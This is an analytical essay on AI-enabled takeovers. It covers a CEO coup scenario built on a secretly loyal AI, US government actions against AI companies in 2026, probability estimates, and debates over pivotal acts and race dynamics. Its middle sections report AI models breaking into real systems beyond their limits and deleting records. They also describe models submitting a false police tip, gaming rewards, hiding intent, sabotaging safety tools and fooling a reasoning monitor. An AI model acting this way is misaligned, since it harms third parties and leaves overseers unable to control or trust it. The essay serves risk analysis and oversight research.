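All three routes lead first to control of one country. In Davidson and colleagues' LessWrong summary of the report, Davidson suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and continue from there. The company could then use that country's decisive strategic advantage instead of needing its own.

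### A worked case

The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, published in October 2025, follows a chief executive who takes over the state from inside. It assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, as the project acknowledges, because developers can't easily be sure they have instilled a goal they cannot inspect. The scenario also assumes that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power and is willing to take it.

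| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The chief executive expects the government to push him aside. He secretly arranges for the company's next AI to serve him. | Alignment works, nobody detects the hidden goal, and the few employees he needs do as he asks. |
| The president sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access. | The government acts too late, and the committee takes advice from the AI it is overseeing. |
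| The company and the committee persuade the government to combine all American AI computing power in one project. | The president believes that the race with China requires it, and chooses this company's AI. |
| Rival chief executives test the AI for hidden loyalties and find none. Officials put their continued suspicion down to envy. | The leading AI can fool every weaker one. |
| Businesses, ministries and the armed forces adopt the AI. | Competition makes it too costly to refuse. |
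| The AI advises everybody, but gives the chief executive the best advice and subtly favours him online. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. | Small, hidden advantages can add up to a change in who governs. |
| He replaces the president's other advisers with loyal people. China's diplomats settle matters with him before they meet the president. | Congress, the courts and the public do not stop him, and China prefers a deal to a war. |

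He ends up like a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the name of a powerless emperor. He could have used the AI to stage a military coup, but he didn't need to.

Once the AI is loyal to him, he breaks few obvious rules. The government intervenes forcefully twice. The committee removes his special access, but it also reassures everybody that the AI is under control. Merging the projects eliminates the competitors who could have exposed him. The government's power does not protect against him because the officials who direct it are taking advice from his AI.

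The takeover in this scenario is easiest to stop at the beginning. If outsiders had been able to monitor the company before the AI became loyal, the later steps would not have followed. The AI Futures Project thinks a suitably worried government could prevent this kind of takeover, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing an AI from developing harmful goals of its own. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive.

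### How far persuasion could go

Readers were most sceptical of the political steps. A commenter on LessWrong objected that slightly biased media and slight sabotage of opponents would probably make little difference. He guessed that they could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold, and he thought the odds without a secret loyalty were very low.

The chance of a takeover with a secret loyalty depends heavily on the chance without one. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by ten gives 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A starting probability of 0.1% would rise to about 1%, and one of 10% to about 53%. If the commenter is right about both the factor and the low starting point, the secret loyalty is worrying but a takeover remains unlikely. The commenter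 said that if a chief executive already had a 10% chance without the secret loyalty, that would be a big enough problem by itself.

He compared the AI's influence to TikTok's. He doubted that the company could have put a candidate much friendlier to the Chinese Communist Party into power, even one who started from a strong position. Many people are trying hard to win elections, and the losers would probably notice if somebody changed the result by a lot. Another reader distinguished between nudging large groups of people, which has been researched a good deal, and persuading a particular person to do a particular thing.

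The scenario's author replied that, besides adjusting social media, the AI would know what each politician wanted and advise all of them at once, on behalf of a man who was already rich and famous. The author tentatively thought that an AI no better at politics than the best humans would have a good chance under these conditions.

Other readers pointed out that the AI in the story is supposed to be far better at politics than any human. The commenter accepted this and said that manipulation by such an AI would more likely than not succeed, so his objection applies to a weaker AI. The two sides still disagreed, mainly about how soon AI could become that good at politics and how much a brilliant politician can achieve. TikTok offers little evidence on either question because it recommends videos rather than drafting the president's speeches.

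### What the government did in 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) considers the company's own government the main obstacle to a takeover by a company, because the government can see the danger coming and step in. The American government revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, after he began to oppose nuclear proliferation. Three events in 2026 suggest how it treats AI companies today.

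In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House two days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, because users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily.

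On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls instead. The department told Anthropic by letter to shut off Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees (Michael Aaron Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A senior official blamed the company's response to the security concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the controls as "unprecedented" (2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on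 1 July (Addington 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

The government took Anthropic's best products off the market three days after the public release of one of them. It acted without waiting for a new law, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, obeyed. The government later lifted the restriction, which Cody thinks shows how hard it was to maintain while customers could get comparable AI elsewhere. But Anthropic had to make concessions first, so the government may have lifted it because it got what it wanted.

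If a company had a decisive lead, nobody else would sell comparable AI, so a ban would do more to stop people from using the technology. A ban would also do more damage to any ministry or army that had come to rely on it, so officials might hesitate to order one.

The government also knew about the problem because Anthropic had released the model and Amazon had told the White House about it. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, Amazon would have had nothing to report. The letter, as Cody describes it, applied to foreign nationals, so it would not have stopped an American executive from using the model inside the company.

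An executive order from the same month created a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order says it is not one. In October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered. A check before release can catch a dangerous product, but a company planning a takeover might not release its best model.

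The Pentagon has separately designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), says the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

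The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A similar fear underlies the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an army depends on AI that its developer can secretly direct. So the government is alert to at least one version of the danger.

The dispute is less reassuring about the government itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies write terms into government contracts to prevent the use of their AI in a coup. A government that can punish a supplier for asking for restrictions can discourage such terms. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. The government power that protects a country from an ambitious chief executive would also help a president who wanted to use the company's AI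 without limits.

The third event was much friendlier. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility that these steps would later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise.

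Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord names no public authority to receive the reports or impose sanctions. This is a serious weakness if the threat comes from the chief executive, who usually has considerable influence over the board. An auditor could still help, provided the audit covered the chief executive's own use of the models and the auditor could report to someone outside the company.

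Görgen also recalls that, days before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites in the middle of the year. The company had not noticed at the time. If a developer can miss what its own AI is doing on government websites, officials cannot count on the developer to warn them about a secret loyalty.

### Whether the government would stay stronger

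These events show that the American government can overpower an AI company in 2026. The government had the police and the courts on its side, and Anthropic needed customers, chips and employees who could lawfully come to work. The events are much weaker evidence about a company with superintelligence. Such a company might still need chips and electricity, but it could do without most of its employees, and it might be able to earn money without selling access to its best model.

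The government would probably keep its physical power longest. An AI that is brilliant at law and persuasion still runs in data centres, and soldiers can cut off the electricity. The decision to send them is the weak point, because officials would have to find out what was happening, agree that it was dangerous and act while they could still manage without the company's AI. Officials did all this within a few days in June 2026, but that case involved a model that anyone could try. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they never find out what they need to know, even though they have months.

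Davidson and colleagues propose that companies tell the government what their AI can do and how they are using their computing power. Companies would also train AI to refuse to help with coups, have independent teams check it for secret loyalties, and apply security rules to senior executives as well as junior staff. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing the strongest models with several independent bodies.

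A determined leader might abolish these protections on the way to power. Davidson and colleagues reply that one person acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight. They also think that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario is like this at first. He orders the AI to be made loyal to him before he has decided whether to use it, because he fears losing influence and finds that nobody can stop him.

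### How likely people think it is

The AI Futures Project estimates a 2% to 20% chance that a single chief executive becomes dictator, provided that AI does not itself take over. The estimate would be higher if it included small groups taking power.

Torges estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. He counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. Routes that involve only a company's leader make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of the others. He considers two routes the likeliest. In one, which he puts at 2% to 10%, an autocratic state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company.

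His figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the 23% would fall to about 12% and the 8% to 4%, not counting takeovers in cases where either assumption fails. The figures also exclude power that becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it.

The estimates depend heavily on how likely control of one country is to lead to control of the world. Torges gives a country about a 70% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and uses this figure for almost every route. Dividing his 8% estimate by 0.7 suggests he gives a company's leader about an 11% chance of taking over a leading country. Somebody who agreed with him about domestic politics but thought a decisive advantage half as likely would have to halve most of his estimates.

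His 8% falls within the AI Futures Project's range, but this is weak confirmation because one estimate is about a single dictator and the other allows up to 24 people. The estimates also aren't independent. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups* and thanked all three people who wrote it for their comments. Torges says much of his analysis comes from the same report and from Hadshar's later work.

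Torges based all these numbers on his intuitions and a simple model whose inputs were also intuitions. He gave each route a range and added up the midpoints. Nobody can check the result against past cases, since no company has ever had an AI workforce that could replace a government's staff. The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the percentages, because it rests on the observable fact that heads of government already command armies and companies do not. The 8% understates the part company leaders could play, because it excludes the alliance with a head of government, in which a company leader might end up sharing power.

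## Whether the organisation could trust its own AI

The estimates by Torges and the AI Futures Project leave out cases in which the AI does not do what its controllers want. These cases matter more in a takeover than almost anywhere else. A programmer can read and test the code an AI writes, and discard it if it is wrong, but an organisation that uses AI to overrule governments has to let it act against capable opponents, faster than people can follow, on plans that nobody in the organisation could have made. If the AI does something the organisation did not want, there may be nobody left with enough power to undo it.

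People already struggle to check what AI does in ordinary development. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did, for similar incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person reading one of these a minute for 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years. An earlier, narrower search had missed an incident from January. Anthropic was checking after the fact, whereas in a takeover the organisation would have to catch a mistake before the AI acted on it.

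### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superintelligence, argues that an organisation cannot avoid the problem by using a weak AI, because no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop all rivals. A leader that only builds a harmless AI gains nothing lasting, because other developers will be able to build a dangerous one within a couple of years. The leader has to do something that stops them all. Yudkowsky thinks anything sufficient would be roughly as hard as destroying every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs, though he does not recommend doing that.

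People can't do this today, so the AI would have to find methods that people could not. Yudkowsky expects that the AI could also use that ability on problems nobody assigned it, including how to get rid of its operators. The organisation's safety would then depend entirely on the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI's goals have to be right on the first attempt that matters. Developers normally train an AI by letting it make mistakes and correcting them, but they can't let it botch several takeovers. So the good behaviour it learns where mistakes are harmless has to carry over to a situation where it could overpower everyone. He would settle for an AI that could do such a task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people, and he thinks current methods won't achieve even that. A safe takeover needs much more, since the AI must also carry out the wishes of a particular board.

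Yudkowsky treats strength as a single quantity, which is questionable. An AI could be superhuman at finding security flaws and poor at politics. A company could also run millions of AIs, each about as good as a skilled person, and get its advantage from their number and speed. People could then understand what any single copy did, but the company would still have to check the combined work of millions of copies, which would probably share the same faults. A narrow hacking system strong enough to disable every rival could also do great damage by attacking the wrong computers. Yudkowsky's claim may be too strong, since it rests largely on nobody having named a counterexample, but the company would have to place a lot of trust in these alternatives too.

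### Why loyalty is hard to confirm

The AI Futures Project wrote a story about a chief executive with an AI that he believes is secretly loyal to him. In the closing notes, it points out that the AI could be using him. Like a loyal AI, a disloyal one might help him gain power, because he is useful to it, but then turn on him later. The two cases look basically identical from the outside, so his successes are almost no evidence that the AI is loyal. He also can't ask the company's safety team to confirm a loyalty that he is hiding from them. The AI Futures Project suggests that he would need to be "unreasonably confident", and that needing such confidence might deter people from trying.

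He could test the AI, but the value of a clean result depends on how many disloyal AIs would fail. Suppose he starts out 90% confident that his AI is loyal. Out of 1,000 AIs like it, 900 would be loyal and 100 disloyal. Suppose also that loyal AIs always pass and that the test catches half of the disloyal ones. Then 950 AIs pass, of which 900 are loyal:

900 ÷ 950 = 94.7%

Now suppose that most disloyal AIs recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that it catches only 5% of them. Then 995 pass:

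900 ÷ 995 = 90.5%

The second test has hardly changed his confidence. To reach 99%, he would need a test that caught 91 of the 100 disloyal AIs. Five independent tests that each caught half of them would take him to 99.7%. But an AI that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so the later tests may add little. His initial 90% is a guess, because nobody has a sample of superintelligences from which to estimate how many are loyal.

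### What AI models did on real websites

Recent incidents suggest how far developers can rely on today's models. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened during security exercises built by an outside partner, in which each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

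Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with a name similar to its target's, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack.

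Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a website that distributes most Python software, and needed an email address to register. Most email providers require a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

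Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, then tested it by editing the record and running the model again. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to judge the systems real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

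Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested the same model and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases, some on US government websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the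 instructions ruled out logging in and entering personal data but not submitting forms. Anthropic did not notice the tip for more than two months. In another case, Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company judged the actions' impact minimal, but cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet.

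None of this is the kind of disloyalty the chief executive has to fear. In the break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to evade oversight. The models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, conditions that ordinary users rarely create.

In a takeover, the organisation would order its AI to break into real systems with the usual safeguards off, and would need it to stop at the limits it had been given. If the AI were too determined to finish its task, it could exceed those limits and start a war, even without being disloyal.

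### Experiments with hidden aims

Disloyalty is harder to study outside experiments, so researchers create something like it on purpose. They often start from reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high score without doing the task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025. A model trained on real coding tasks used in developing Claude began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. According to the article's headline, the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time.

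Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it was possible to cheat. They then tested it in simulations where another AI supplied the responses of every outside system. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Flawed training tasks can evidently produce a drive for high scores that carries over to very different tasks, although Anthropic does not think they are the only cause of misalignment.

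Developers do not always catch such problems in time. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything as serious as the Mythos 5 break-in. Those checks had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three break-ins that it studied in depth:

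| Monitoring system | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably catch this kind of behaviour |
| Filters against hacking in the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters on autonomous actions in Claude's coding tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

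The last monitor missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A chief executive relying on that monitor would have received no warning about the model he most needed to catch. The other results are encouraging, but Anthropic knew by then what it was looking for. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself in a fraction of its training runs, which might teach a model to conceal what it is doing.

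In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The successors took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might wrongly decide that those are simulated too. The experiment cannot show which, and a leader testing a superintelligence would have the same difficulty.

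### The case for trusting it anyway

Optimists can point out that models mostly do what people ask. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. It found no long-term strategic deception. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

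One violation in 10,000 responses is a good record for an office assistant. If a takeover took 10,000 steps and each carried that risk independently, the chance of getting through all of them without a violation would be 37%. This calculation overstates the danger because many violations would be trivial. But an average over ordinary work is weak evidence of how an AI would behave in the rare situation where it could gain a great deal by disobeying.

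A better argument for optimism is that developers can fix problems once they find them. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its older experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. It also found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5.

AI can also help with the checking, since it can read far more than people can and can block an action before it takes effect. But the checker has to be trustworthy as well. Anthropic has published further experiments in which leading models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. One motive it discusses is protecting another model, which would be a serious fault in an AI used as an inspector. An organisation could use inspectors from several developers to make collusion less likely, though if it had a large lead it would again be relying on AI weaker than its own. It could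 also invite outsiders to check, as Anthropic did when it gave the evaluation group METR wide access to transcripts and employees, but an organisation planning a takeover would have reason to avoid giving that access.

A developer with a long lead could also use some of that time to work on safety. Anthropic has done this on a small scale. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training because a model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

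How much safety research an organisation could do during its lead depends on whether AI speeds up that research too. If it sped up eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's median assumption for software research, a three-month lead would allow 24 months' worth of safety research at the old human pace. If half of the work still had to be done at that pace, the same lead would allow only about five months' worth.

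### Christiano's warning and the pressure to act

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his message as chilling. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because graders find it harder to tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, and when they can't, they give both the same score. The model that padded its answers with caveats exploited this weakness, but clumsily enough that people noticed.

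Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion, but the organisation would then be asking an AI it cannot fully trust how to make the next one trustworthy.

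In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, he meant AI systems pursuing goals of their own that people could no longer stop. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he hopes governments will slow development enough to make it too high. But he led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, so he knows the methods a leading developer would have to rely on.

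If the leader slows down, its rivals keep working and could overtake it. Christiano adds that AI companies' security is weak, so a model held back for safety reasons might be stolen. Suppose a leader could spend another month running the test that catches half of all disloyal AIs and repairing any it caught. This would raise its chance of having a loyal AI from 90% to 95%. If the leader thought being overtaken was as bad as being betrayed, it would skip the test whenever the chance of being overtaken that month was above about 5%.

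Most people outside the leading company might not care much which company came first, but a disloyal superintelligence would be as dangerous to them as to its owner. If the leading company follows its own interests, it will therefore tend to act sooner than everyone else would want.

Companies can reduce this pressure by agreeing to slow down together. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or paused some training and releases, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither was stopping. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to set its pace. An organisation planning to overrule its rivals could hardly join such a scheme honestly, because verification would let those rivals see what it was doing.

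## Using AGI to stop rival projects by force

Suppose a developer builds AGI first and has good reason to trust it. Its competitors are only months behind, and one of them may soon build an AGI that nobody can control. A pivotal act would remove that danger. In the usual examples, the first developer uses its AGI to stop the other projects by force.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which the AGI would build microscopic machines that spread across the world and destroy the chips. He means the example only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and he thinks machines that had to hunt for chips everywhere would be needlessly hard to align. He thinks every pivotal act anyone has thought of would outrage the public, so he picked one he could truthfully say he did not advocate. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether they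 would work on an AI strong enough to destroy the chips.

### The argument and Critch's reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out the case for a pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022):

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI and kill everyone.
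3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch had heard this from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He accepts the first two steps but thinks the third does not follow, because a company with AGI doesn't have to use it to attack anyone. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

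He also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people who will tolerate its hostility to the rest of the world, which makes other institutions reluctant to work with it. As it grows, its employees begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once the AGI works, they feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Employees who leave tell other companies about the plan, and those companies then fear for their property and physical safety. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employees who would break into other companies for the greater good, because they might also walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive.

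The founding of OpenAI supports the claim about fear. Musk's suspicion of DeepMind's ambitions, justified or not, helped create another leading competitor.

Critch does not object to humanity having a way to shut down a dangerous project. He would like to see non-nuclear devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet. But he does not want AI developers planning to build them. An AGI that designed an attack using such devices might be deceiving its developer, and other developers would race harder if they knew that a competitor was preparing to destroy their hardware.

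His second post describes how several institutions could do the job together, which he calls a "pivotal process". For example, some companies and states might design the pulse devices, while others made the internet more secure or installed the devices in their own territory. This would take far more coordination than a pivotal act, and Critch doesn't promise that it would succeed. He thinks it would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and no company would alarm everyone else by preparing to change it alone.

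Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary." Another commenter asked what the system would do if it suspected a dangerous AI in China or Russia, since firing a pulse device there would be much like firing a missile.

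These objections are fair, because sharing the work among many institutions doesn't make it voluntary for a country that wants no part of it, though it does mean that more people have to agree before anyone uses force. Yudkowsky has since supported force by states. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, cites his 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Under such a treaty, governments would have the means to shut down a project without needing an AGI to carry out the attack.

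### Whether persuasion could work in time

Defenders of the pivotal act mostly agree with Critch that a regulated solution would be better, but they doubt that it will come in time. A commenter under the first post wrote that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world in which most organisations are unconcerned about AGI, so it doesn't help to tell these people that this is the UN's job if they can't make the UN care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter added. Another commenter thought that many proponents give a pivotal act a low chance of success and regulation an even lower one.

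Governments have acted more readily than this suggests. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models within days of hearing about a security problem. But that was one government acting against one company under its own laws, and it lifted the restriction within weeks. A worldwide halt would need at least China's agreement. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks about AI, which is still far from an enforced limit.

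Even partial success at persuasion would help. According to one of Critch's commenters, a group with little political support needs an extremely powerful AI, but with more support it can manage with a weaker one, which is easier to align and test. If Yudkowsky is right that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act alone, the group has a reason to look for allies.

The second step of the argument is also open to doubt. Another commenter suggested that a safe AGI could protect people from unsafe ones without shutting them all down. For instance, it could develop vaccines against engineered viruses and disable another AI only if that AI tried to harm many people. The commenter conceded that a cautious leader might lose its lead to less cautious projects, and that this protection would then fail.

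A company with AGI would itself judge whether persuasion was hopeless, and it would gain more power than anyone else by deciding that it was. Its employees might sincerely believe that governments would never listen, but they would have little reason to keep trying once force looked easy.

### How a plan to take over affects a race

A simple game illustrates roughly how much a takeover plan could add to the danger of a race. Two equally capable developers each value winning at 1, a win by their rival at u, and a catastrophe at −1. If only one races to AGI, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.1. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but their haste raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.1 + x.

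Suppose the rival is already racing. A developer that stays out can expect

0.9u − 0.1

and a developer that joins in can expect

(0.9 − x) × (1 + u)/2 − (0.1 + x)

Joining is better as long as x is less than 0.9(1 − u)/(3 + u). The limit depends heavily on what the rival would do with its victory:

| | Rival would share the benefits (u = 0.5) | Rival plans to seize control (u = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
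| Value of staying out | 0.35 | −0.55 |
| Value of joining | 0.575 − 1.75x | 0.125 − 1.25x |
| Most extra risk worth accepting | about 13 percentage points | 54 percentage points |
| Total risk of catastrophe at that limit | about 23% | 64% |

A developer facing a tolerable rival should stay out of the race unless racing adds little risk. If the rival plans to take over the world, the developer should join even when a catastrophe is more likely than not. Two developers can end up racing on these terms even if neither is reckless and both are wrong about each other, because each acts on what it believes about the other.

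Fear can also trap both developers in a race that neither wants. Suppose that each developer gets 0 if neither races, and that racing adds 40 percentage points of risk. If each expects the other to seize control, racing is worth −0.375 to each, but staying out while the other races is worth −0.55. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. With u = 0.5, this trap doesn't arise, because a developer that sensibly joins a race can always expect at least 0.35, which is more than it would get if neither raced.

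A forum post titled *Claim* uses a similar game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive AI races. In this game, such a plan also makes joining a race less dangerous, because the world risks a catastrophe only once if the winner immediately stops its rival, but twice if both developers finish. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of catastrophe, haste adds no risk, and u is 0.5. If both would finish, the combined risk is 36% (1 − 0.8²), and a developer would stay out because it expects 0.12 from joining and 0.2 from staying out. If the winner will stop the loser, joining adds no second attempt and is worth 0.4, so the developer joins.

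Proponents of the pivotal act want to prevent that second attempt. Doing so makes the world safer if both developers would otherwise finish. But the plan also gives a developer that is still deciding whether to race a reason to start, and any haste that follows is a further drawback.

The numbers are only illustrations. A real developer would not know u or x, and might value winning for reasons unrelated to the rival's plans. The game still suggests that a leader could reduce the danger by making its victory less frightening to its rivals, but they would have to believe its promises.

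### Why foreign states might attack first

A company could not destroy the world's AI chips without attacking other countries, and their governments would probably hold its home government responsible. They might also attack before the company was ready. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger follows from the same assumption that makes a race attractive. Americans who want to race believe that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even an opponent's nuclear deterrent. If the Chinese and Russian governments believe this too, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and know that they have to act before it succeeds, because afterwards they could no longer deter anyone.

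Rival states could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would accept the loss of some data centres rather than risk a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build AGI in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. They also cite public statements that would worry Beijing, such as a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Critch's point about companies also applies to states, since announcing the intention frightens others into acting.

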